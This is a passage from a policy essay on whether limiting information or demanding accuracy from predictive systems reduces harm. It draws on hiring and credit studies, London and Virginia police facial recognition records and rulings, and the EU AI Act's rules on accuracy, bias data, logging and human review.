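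The law professor Sonja Starr and the economist Amanda Agan tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the bans took effect, varying whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name and whether they had a conviction. At companies that had to remove the question about criminal records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43 percent more afterwards. Because the applicants were fictitious, the experiment can show how employers responded to applications but not how the bans affected employment.

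Using a national survey, Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated that the bans reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. That finding is now disputed. Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the coding of the laws and got a similar result from the same survey, but found no clear effect in a second, much larger survey. The economist Evan Rose found that Seattle's law did little for the people with records it was supposed to help. The evidence that employers treated Black applicants worse when choosing whom to call is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer of them ended up in work.

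Some states also bar employers from checking applicants' credit reports. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson estimated that these bans reduced the rate at which Black jobseekers found work by 7 to 16 percent, even though Black applicants have worse credit records on average. Their explanation, as Fulford and Nagypál summarise it, is that a group's average record matters less than how much employers learn from the reports about applicants in that group. If an employer can already predict fairly well how white applicants will perform, but not how Black applicants will, a credit report changes its view of a Black applicant more. A ban then removes the best evidence a strong Black applicant had. This resembles Blattner and Nelson's finding that lenders refuse good minority borrowers because their scores are noisy.

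### When removing information helps

Zimmerman, one of the economists who studied Chile's deletion of credit information, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that often "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". The exceptions indicate which limits on information can reduce harm.

The risk is lower when decision-makers can't replace the missing fact with a cruder guess. Dropping sex from a German car insurer's formula made premiums nearly sex-neutral for middle-aged drivers because few other facts in the formula indicated a driver's sex. Employers barred from asking about convictions can still guess from names, addresses and ages. Chilean banks still had data on loan sizes and credit lines, but in those data poor people with clean records looked like poor people without them.

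It also helps if few people can leave. British drivers must have liability insurance, so a young woman facing an extra £231 had to pay it or stop driving. Safer drivers mostly had to stay, so the pool was unlikely to unravel as the voluntary pool does in the worked example. Chilean borrowers, by contrast, could borrow less and did, and an employer can easily interview someone else.

Removing a record can do the most good when the record itself shuts people out of opportunities, whatever it predicts. The clearest case is from Sweden, where Bos, Breza and Liberman studied people who had defaulted on pawnshop loans. When the default left their files sooner, their employment rate rose by roughly 3 percentage points within a year, and they earned about 7 percent more. A person who can't get a job because of an old debt is also less able to pay the next one, so the record can help cause the defaults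 it predicts.

American evidence points the other way. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used the fact that one kind of bankruptcy leaves a credit file after seven years and another after ten. When the record disappeared, credit card limits rose by about half over three years, but employment hardly moved, and they could rule out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points. Bans on employer credit checks in 11 states also had no measurable effect on work among people who had been bankrupt. That sample differs from Bartik and Nelson's, which covers Black jobseekers in general, so both results can hold.

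Dobbie and colleagues then found that people with a deleted bankruptcy, which lenders could no longer see, were 11.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a mortgage than people who had never filed, whose rate was 11.7 percent. Yet they were about as likely as anyone else to be in the same job three years later. Since an old bankruptcy is nearly useless to employers, though useful to lenders, barring employers from seeing it does them little harm, even if it helps few jobseekers. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that Swedish employers reacted more strongly because far fewer Swedes fall behind on debts, which makes a default there a much worse sign.

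A permanent rule must also account for changes in behaviour, because people who expect a record to be deleted have less reason to avoid getting one. Chile's 2012 deletion applied only to past defaults, so Liberman and colleagues could leave out this effect. But Congress had ordered a similar deletion in 2002, so borrowers may reasonably expect another. Within three years of the 2012 law, the number of people with a reported default was nearly back to its old level.

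## Police facial recognition: what the records show

Some police forces publish how often they use facial recognition and how often it is wrong, which insurers and lenders seldom do for their predictions. These records make it possible to check whether use grows as accuracy improves. Facial recognition is also AI, unlike most of the scores and formulas in the credit and insurance evidence. A court in England and the legislature in Virginia both demanded better evidence of accuracy from the police. Police in England then scanned far more faces, while hardly any police departments in Virginia adopted the technology.

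### The Bridges ruling and the tests that followed

Live facial recognition software converts faces into sets of numbers and compares them. If a passer-by's face is similar enough to one on the watchlist, officers receive an alert, look at both images and decide whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes the data of everyone it doesn't match, according to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The police set the threshold, which is the degree of similarity that triggers an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

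Early results were poor. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, researchers at the University of Essex, observed six of them and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The Met preferred to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1 percent. The two figures are compatible because most passers-by are not on the watchlist and trigger no alert, so the error rate per face can be tiny even when most alerts are wrong.

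Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds he was in, once in 2017 and once in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and because its assessment of the risks to personal data was flawed.

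The force had also neglected its equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes. The judges heard no clear evidence that the software was biased, but they objected that the force had never tried to find out, either by itself or through independent tests. The manufacturer kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, and the judges held that this did not excuse the police from checking. The ruling required the police to check for bias but did not set any level of accuracy.

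Bridges lost on a point that matters more for aggregate harm, his argument that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned as well as on him. The judges replied that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because many others experience it, and that the question was not one of simple multiplication. The formula for total harm uses that multiplication. On the judges' reasoning, a practice that does almost no harm to each passer-by stays proportionate however many people the police scan.

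In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, independently tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police use. With 10,000 people on the watchlist and a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 percent of the listed people who walked past and falsely flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At lower thresholds it falsely flagged Black people significantly more often than others. At 0.6 and above, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups.

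The Met now normally uses a threshold of 0.64. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force cites the laboratory's work as evidence that the system is accurate and balanced at that setting. The evidence of balance is weaker than it sounds, because strict settings produce so few false matches that only a large difference between groups would show. The system also misses more wanted people at 0.64 than it would at 0.6. Police records don't count these misses, since nobody knows which wanted people walked past unrecognised.

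### London's policy and the growth in scanning

In February 2024 Met officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer who works with young people affected by violence. The facial recognition system had matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the list but still questioned him, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. That May he and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court.

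The Met reviewed its policy and published a new one on 11 September 2024. Officers may now use live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important infrastructure, or when specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The policy lists who may go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment and assess whether the intrusion is proportionate. It restricts where the police may scan and whom they may look for, but doesn't cap the number of faces scanned.

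The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests, ten false alerts and more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. The force made 203 deployments and received 2,077 alerts, according to Jacques (2025) in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. The newest figures, in the right-hand column below, are totals of the entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which logs each deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026.

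| | Year to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned (estimate) | 3.15 million | 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,495 |
| Error per face | 1 in 315,000 | 1 in 273,000 |
| Error per alert | 1 in 208 | 1 in 169 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | 3,270 | 3,110 |

At the 2026 pace, the Met would scan about 5.9 million faces in a full year, nearly twice the earlier figure. People who pass the cameras more than once are counted each time.

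The error rate per face is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, and it has fallen roughly 300-fold since the trials. The error rate per alert matters to an officer deciding whether to trust a match. In the trials, the researchers could confirm fewer than one match in five, while the Met now counts more than 99 alerts in 100 as correct. The Met's figure includes some "unconfirmed" alerts, where officers believed the match was right but could not establish it.

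The error rate hardly changed between the two columns. At the earlier rate, 4.65 million scans would have produced about 15 false alerts, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and the actual 17. The additional errors in 2026 therefore came from additional scanning.

Over the longer period, improved accuracy almost certainly made this growth possible. If the system still wrongly flagged one face in 1,000, the scans in the 2026 log would have produced about 4,650 false alerts, or three for every arrest. Officers would have spent most of their time questioning the wrong people, and it's hard to imagine the Met running nearly 300 deployments that way. This is good evidence for one step in the objection to accuracy rules, that better systems lead to wider use.

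Whether wider use raised total harm depends almost entirely on how much harm a correct scan does. Suppose each false alert causes distress and lost time equivalent to £500. The 17 false alerts then do £8,500 of harm, and the 4.65 million scans would do as much if each did about a fifth of a penny's worth. Someone who values the harm of a correct scan at any noticeable amount will conclude that correct scans do nearly all the harm and that it has grown with use, while someone who values it at zero will conclude that the system does almost no harm.

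Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on facial recognition, puts the harm of a scan close to zero. In The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), she describes a "fleeting engagement" of two sets of facial data, which the system then destroys. The force also cites a survey by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime in which 85 percent of respondents backed the technology. The question was about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk, so the result doesn't show that Londoners would accept every use.

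Campaigners object to the scan itself, because it lets the police check large crowds of people they have no reason to suspect. Eliminating false alerts would not weaken that objection. It is strongest at political events, where some people may stay away to avoid the cameras. In May 2026 the Met used the technology for the first time as part of policing a protest, an anti-immigration march in central London. According to that day's log, cameras at King's Cross scanned 13,111 faces, and there were three alerts and three arrests.

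Correct matches can also do harm. In the year to September 2025, 1,115 alerts led to no arrest, and only ten of them were false. Many watchlists include people who are not wanted for arrest but must obey court conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The police stopped the other 27 because the system had recognised them correctly. Many people would regard those checks as a benefit, but they still burden the people stopped, and a count of false alerts does not include that burden.

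The cameras also helped police make 962 arrests, more than a quarter of which involved violence against women and girls, according to the Met. One man arrested at the 2025 Carnival had been wanted for harassment for almost ten years, so ordinary policing had not found him. In other cases, the cameras may only have sped up an arrest that officers would have made anyway. No published record separates the two groups, which limits any estimate of the benefit.

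### Who receives the false alerts

Eight of the ten people the system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). Officers stopped six of the ten, each for less than five minutes, and arrested none. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

That judgement depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, which the 2026 log doesn't record. Assuming every passer-by is equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts are for Black people reaches 5 percent only when about half the passers-by are Black. In the 2021 census, Lewisham had the largest share of Black residents of any London borough, about 27 percent. At that share, the chance is below 0.1 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation unless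 the crowds had a much larger share of Black people than the borough.

However, Black people can face more false matches even if the software handles all faces equally well. A false match usually pairs two people of similar appearance, often of the same ethnicity, so a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble somebody on a watchlist if Black people make up a large part of it. A laboratory test with a balanced watchlist won't find this effect, because it comes from the police's choice of whom to list. The watchlists have also grown, from about 16,800 names in early January 2026 to about 18,600 in October, which gives every passer-by more chances of a false match.

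Where the police send the cameras matters in a similar way. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a report by a London Assembly member, argues that the Met's use of the cameras contributes to some Londoners being "overpoliced and under protected". It also criticises the Met for not publishing the full cost of deployments, without which nobody can compare the cameras with other ways of spending the money. In the example of police searches, concentrating on one group raised both the hit rate and total crime. Live facial recognition looks for named people instead of predicting who will offend, so the same argument applies only to where the police send the cameras.

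### How many arrests in early 2026

Published figures for early 2026 differ by a factor of ten. *England* (2026), by Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties, reports that 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of the year led to 44 arrests. That would mean about 38,600 scans per arrest, twelve times the previous year's figure.

The Met's log had a running total of 1.70 million faces and 444 arrests on 17 April. Statewatch's figure has the same number of faces, but its number of arrests differs by one digit, probably because somebody dropped a 4. By the end of April the log had reached 1.94 million faces and 505 arrests, or about 3,850 faces per arrest. The true figure is somewhat worse than the average for the whole log, but far better than the one being circulated.

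South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives 1,010 arrests from more than 3.5 million faces scanned in calendar year 2025, while the Met's annual report gives 962 arrests from 3.15 million. Both can be right, because they cover different twelve-month periods.

### Croydon, the railways and Essex

The Met usually mounts its cameras on vans. In Croydon, south London, it spent six months testing cameras fixed to lampposts, which officers watched remotely while colleagues made stops in the street. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot*, and the system produced one false alert.

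The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. At that rate, the cameras would have run for about 100 hours, or roughly four hours a week. The force also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier, and that offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent.

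The fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras worked. The Met compared two periods in Croydon, but did not compare Croydon with a similar area that had no cameras. If crime in comparable town centres fell by 8 percent over the same months, the cameras could explain only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall. Police also tend to choose places where crime has recently been high, and crime in such places often falls back without any intervention. Some offenders may have moved a few streets away. Removing 170 wanted people could still have prevented crimes, but measuring how many would require at least one comparison area.

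British Transport Police, which covers the railways, ran its own trial and later extended it to London Underground stations (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The cost was about 64 pence a face.

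| Force or trial | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 170 | 2,800 |
| Met, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 1,495 | 3,100 |
| Essex Police, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| Rail trial | 500,000 | 0 | – |

The Essex figures come from The Guardian, via Statewatch. The rail trial had fewer errors per face than the Met, at one in 500,000, but it scanned half a million people and led directly to no arrests. It would still have met a rule that set only a maximum error rate. The difference between the forces is probably how many wanted people walk past their cameras, which depends on the watchlist, the location and the officers available to respond.

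### The April 2026 ruling

On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed the case that Thompson and Carlo had brought. The judges asked whether the 2024 policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough to count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. Accuracy played little part in the decision. In its summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the court stressed that it was not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool.

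The claimants argued that the police could in practice pick almost any busy place in London. They relied on Bridges, where the Court of Appeal had found no clear limits on who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The judges said the new policy limited both. Under it, the police select hotspots using crime data, intelligence and the force's operational experience, and the number of people passing is not a criterion. The judges accepted evidence that many busy places don't qualify and some quiet ones do. They also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since Bridges.

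The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the arrests justify scanning several million people a year, or whether it is acceptable that eight of ten false alerts involved Black people. Both questions bear on total harm. Thompson was stopped under the old policy, and the Met paid him to settle that part of the case.

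Accuracy mattered more in the political debate than in the judgment. Responding to the ruling, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, cited the small number of false alerts and said the question was now why the police "would choose not to" use the technology. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* then set out an expansion in the West End, London's main shopping and entertainment district. Officers will watch the camera feeds remotely, as in Croydon, so the vans can be used elsewhere.

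### The government's plans

The expansion is national. After riots in the summer of 2024, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised wider use of facial recognition. A year later the government announced ten vans for seven forces, and in January 2026 it promised to fund another 40, enough to give every force in England and Wales at least one. Four forces used live facial recognition for the first time in the six months before Statewatch's article. Accurate software can't explain all of the growth, because government money and public alarm over disorder would have pushed the police towards the technology whatever the laboratory found.

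The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published on 4 November 2026, sets out plans for a law that would give specific powers and duties to the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would replace several existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The document describes the framework as supporting the adoption of new surveillance technology as well as restraining it. If the law works as intended, it will remove some of the legal uncertainty that has held forces back, so their use of the technology may well rise under stricter rules.

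William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had watched recent deployments and seen differences in practice between forces. His statement lists questions the plans leave open, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. These questions matter to total harm at least as much as the error rate does, because the answers will determine how many people the police scan and for what purpose.

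According to Statewatch, many opponents of facial recognition argued for years mainly that it made mistakes, particularly with Black faces. That argument weakens as mistakes become rarer, but objections that don't depend on mistakes remain. Statewatch cites David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, who wrote in 2020 about the effects of face scanning on personal autonomy, democracy and social cohesion.

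Opponents who asked for accuracy may thus have helped to expand a practice they dislike for other reasons. This is the most plausible way for an accuracy demand to have increased use in this case, but it's hard to prove because politicians and police chiefs had their own reasons to expand. The demand also did good. If nobody had tested the software, forces might have run it at the lower thresholds where the laboratory found that it flagged Black people more often.

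### Virginia's 98 percent rule

Virginia provides another test of the same idea. In 2021 its legislature banned local police from using facial recognition, with bipartisan support. In 2022 it lifted the ban and set conditions. The ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group, opposed the change as an expansion of an invasive and unreliable technology, and nearly 900 people emailed the governor to ask for a veto.

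Virginia's new law allows the state to approve only facial recognition software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated. The software must have scored at least 98 percent "true positives" on relevant test images and show only minimal differences between demographic groups. Under the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), software passes if it reaches 98 percent on at least five of NIST's sets of images when it compares two faces, or on three sets when it searches a large collection. Many vendors, including Clearview AI and Idemia, met the standard and are on the approved list.

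The 98 percent covers only one kind of error. For searches, the approved list refers to NIST's measure of how often the right person ranks first when the system applies no minimum similarity score. Suppose the police search for a burglar who isn't in the database. The software still returns the most similar face, which belongs to somebody else. A system could pass the test and still produce an innocent suspect in every such search. Virginia's standard therefore limits misses but barely addresses false matches. London's records count false alerts, but they can't show how many people the system missed.

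The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology* also restricts use directly. The version for the State Police that applied until July 2026 allows searches only for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a missing person. An operator who searches for any other purpose commits a crime. Officers may not track an identified person in public in real time, which rules out much of what the Met does. They can't use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, although defendants can use a match to show their innocence.

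Hardly any police departments used the permission. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024 (*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report*, 2025). It then surveyed 199 departments and got usable answers from 154, of which 151 said they hadn't used it. The other three had used it without reporting it. Two withheld reports to protect continuing investigations, as the law allows, and the third didn't know it had to report.

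Police departments that didn't use facial recognition most often cited lack of money, followed by never having considered it and lack of staff. Some cited the difficulty of complying with the state's policy and reporting rules, but less often. The accuracy standard isn't among the reported reasons. So the standard didn't increase use and, as far as the answers show, didn't reduce it either.

In Virginia, lawmakers demanded accuracy and accurate software was available, but use stayed close to zero, so there was almost no additional harm. Use could still grow, because two years is a short time, small departments buy new equipment slowly, and 26 departments said they might consider the technology within two years. That growth is likely to depend on money and interest. In England the government paid for the vans, while in Virginia many departments said they couldn't afford the software or had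 never thought of using it.

A comparison of two places can't isolate the cause, because they also differ in the kind of facial recognition, the size of the forces and the strictness of the other rules. It does suggest that an accuracy requirement removes an obstacle to use, and that use then grows only where somebody wants to pay for it.

### What happened in American cities

Most American police use facial recognition to search a collection of photographs for a face from a crime scene, not to scan crowds. In a 2022 study, the American criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and his colleagues compared cities whose police used the technology with cities whose police did not. Racial disparities in arrests were larger in the cities that used it, with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people.

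The 2022 comparison can't show that the technology caused the gap. Police departments that buy facial recognition may be larger, better funded or already more active in Black neighbourhoods, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. They suggested several possible causes, including software that handles Black faces badly and officers who trust its results too much. More accurate software would reduce the harm from the first cause but might increase the harm from the second, since officers have more reason to trust a system that is usually right.

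A 2024 study by Johnson and another group of colleagues used a stronger method. It compared changes in crime across 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, before and after police adopted facial recognition, with changes over the same years in cities that hadn't adopted it. Homicide and other serious violence fell in the adopting cities relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that adoption led to excessive policing or wider racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

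This result counts against the view that wider use must raise total harm. Fewer murders is a very large benefit that a count of wrongful stops would leave out. One weakness of the study is that cities choose when to adopt facial recognition. A city that buys the software may also hire detectives or improve its crime laboratory in the same year, and the study's estimate of the software's effect would then include the effects of those changes.

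The two studies are compatible because the first covers arrests more broadly, while the second covers only arrests for violence, where police have less discretion over whom to pursue. Officers have more discretion over minor offences, and a tool that makes identification easier could widen existing disparities even if every identification were correct. Neither study measured how accurate each city's software was, so they can't show whether more accurate systems did more good or more harm than less accurate ones.

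## What robustness and verifiability rules ask for in practice

Laws and technical standards show what an organisation must or may do, but unlike loan records or police logs, they don't show what happens when it does. There is little other evidence on the European AI Act yet, because its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

### Deciding that a system is accurate enough

The Act sets no minimum score, so developers have to set their own. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide that decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what score to accept. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, but a lender faces the same choices.

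Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. The lender can run its scoring tool with a lenient or a strict cut-off.

| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| People refused who would have repaid | 10 | 90 |
| People approved who will default | 80 | 40 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 91% | 87% |
| Share of defaulters refused | 20% | 60% |
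| Share of refusals that are right | 67% | 40% |

The most familiar metric, the share of all decisions that are right, is higher at the lenient cut-off. It is an easy test, since a lender that approved everyone would score 90 percent. If the lender instead judges the tool by the share of defaulters it refuses, the strict cut-off scores higher. With the strict cut-off, 40 fewer people take loans they can't repay, but 80 more people who would have repaid are refused.

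The lender can combine both kinds of error in a single figure, but it must then decide how much harm a bad loan does relative to a wrongful refusal. If a bad loan is twice as harmful, the two cut-offs tie, and if it is more harmful than that, the strict one is better. Many popular metrics have a weighting built in. Balanced accuracy, for example, averages the share of good payers approved and the share of defaulters refused, which gives 59 percent for the lenient cut-off and 75 percent for the strict one. This treats a bad loan as nine times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, only because good payers outnumber defaulters nine to one. Reporting each metric separately makes the trade-off easier to see, but the lender must then set a pass mark for each.

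Measurement also affects who bears the errors. Suppose 200 of the applicants have short credit files, and the strict tool is right for 67 percent of them and 92 percent of everyone else. They are a fifth of the applicants but suffer half of the 130 errors. If the lender tests the tool on 1,000 past customers, of whom only 50 have short files, the score rises from 87 to 91 percent although the tool hasn't changed. With only 50 people with short files in the test, the tool's true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that a sample can match the population on sex and on ethnicity separately and still contain too few Black women to show how well a system works for them.

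Finally, the lender has to decide what score is good enough. It might compare the tool with its loan officers, but the average officer may be right 85 percent of the time and the best one 90 percent, so the strict tool would pass one comparison and fail the other. The tool can meet an overall pass mark of 85 percent despite poor results for short files. Requiring 85 percent for every group would reveal those results and might lead the lender to buy better data. But the lender could also meet that requirement by rejecting everyone with a short file, which would remove their errors from the test and deny all 200 of them a loan.

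Each of these lenders could plausibly satisfy the Act's accuracy rule. The Act requires developers to document their metrics, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups. Neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a metric, and in most cases developers assess their own compliance. An authority that rejects a lender's reasoning can fine the lender up to €15 million, but it has no official number to cite. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness to guide developers through the procedure but leave the hard choices to them. They accept the open wording because high-risk uses vary too much for one threshold. Virginia's 98 percent rule supports this view, since it limits missed matches but barely limits false ones.

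Checks for bias leave developers similar freedom. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so a developer can choose one that makes its system look fair. For example, a lender might assess two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 200 future defaulters in Group A and 100 in Group B. Its tool refuses half the defaulters in each group, and half the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted, so it treats the groups equally on both measures. But it also refuses 100 of the 800 good payers in Group A (12.5 percent) and 50 of the 900 in Group B (5.6 percent). The lender can truthfully report equal treatment on two measures, even though a good payer in Group A is more than twice as likely to be refused.

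### Fairness checks and sensitive data

Comparing errors between ethnic groups requires some information about applicants' ethnicity. The same difficulty arose in the German car insurance study, where the most neutral pricing method required insurers to keep recording customers' sex.

In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing a tool to predict which defendants would endanger the public if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate overall but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. Option B spreads its errors evenly across race and sex but makes slightly more of them for everyone. Option C is as accurate as A and spreads its errors as evenly as B, but needs more sensitive personal data about defendants, and perhaps about other people whose records were used to build it.

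A rule that demands accuracy counts against Option B, and a rule against bias counts against Option A. A court that must follow both rules but has no rule about privacy will choose Option C. Everyone the tool assesses then gives up more information, including the people it judges correctly. In the formula for total harm, this lowers the error rate, e, but raises the harm of a correct use, c.

Bambauer and Zarsky criticise lawmakers for promising accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias all at once without ranking them. They predict that such rules will either become box-ticking exercises or let regulators find fault with any tool afterwards. Where the law sets no priorities, they would accept almost any well-considered trade-off as fair enough. The weakness of this proposal is that it leaves the trade-off to the organisation that chooses the tool, while other people bear the errors and the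 loss of privacy. AI Now, a research institute, prefers outright bans on some uses. Bambauer and Zarsky reply that the value of a ban depends partly on how well people would decide without the tool, since an unaided judge may be less accurate and more biased.

They also suggest asking first whether an organisation should sort people at all, since it could instead share a resource equally, hold a lottery or run a queue. The Affordable Care Act, an American health law, stops insurers from using existing illnesses to set the terms and price of a plan, so a more accurate prediction of a patient's costs can't raise her premium. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't cover this choice, because it applies only once somebody has decided to build a system.

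European law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who must look for harmful bias and correct it. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment that also postponed the accuracy duty, replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

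- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict any re-use, and the developer applies up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
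- The developer records why it needed the data.

Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the makers and users of all other AI. They may rely on it where bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system, and can also arise in systems that are not high-risk. The permission takes effect before the high-risk duties so that developers can prepare for them.

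The newly covered organisations may check for bias but don't have to. The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the article as a possible way to test credit scores and insurance prices for discrimination. The Commission's draft guidelines leave car insurance off the high-risk list, so a car insurer that suspects its prices disadvantage an ethnic group may now collect the data to find out, or choose not to.

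EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concludes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. In January 2026, two European data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to allow processing of such data only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, according to the National Law Review. The final text includes the words "strictly necessary", but their effect will depend on enforcement.

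Some of the conditions that protect privacy also make the results of bias tests harder to verify. If a bank deletes its data on ethnicity after fixing a bias, and isn't allowed to share the data with anyone else, an independent researcher can't repeat the test, and the public has to trust the bank's own account of what it found.

### Logs and double checks

Verifiability rules also involve record-keeping. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor performance. Its *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

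For remote biometric identification, the logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to any match, and who checked the result. The Act doesn't apply in London, but the Metropolitan Police's 2026 figures give an idea of scale. Of 4.65 million faces scanned, 2,878 led to alerts, so a log of this kind would hold only about one face in every 1,600. But it would include the 17 people the system wrongly flagged, and keep their images for months.

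Such a log lets an investigator count false alerts but not the wanted people the system missed, because it needn't contain faces that produced no match. To find the misses afterwards, the police would have to store every face the cameras scanned. A controlled test, in which people on the watchlist walk past the cameras, can estimate the misses with far less data. Demands to verify the same system can therefore differ greatly in how much they intrude on privacy.

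*Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, also bars anyone from acting on a biometric identification until at least two competent and trained people have separately confirmed it. According to the preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences. The preamble also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the double check is disproportionate under European or national law, so the rule may not apply to some of the most frequent users of these systems.

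A second check helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two people wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one false match in a hundred gets past both, but if the same resemblances fool them both, one in ten still does. Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This could well get worse as systems improve, because a checker who has seen 168 correct alerts in a row may look less carefully at the next one. Recognising a mistake isn't always enough either, as the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson doubted the match but still questioned him.

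The double check does little to limit how widely a system is used, because the work grows with the number of alerts rather than scans. A more accurate system produces fewer false alerts, so its owner can scan more people without hiring more checkers.

### Whom a robust system protects

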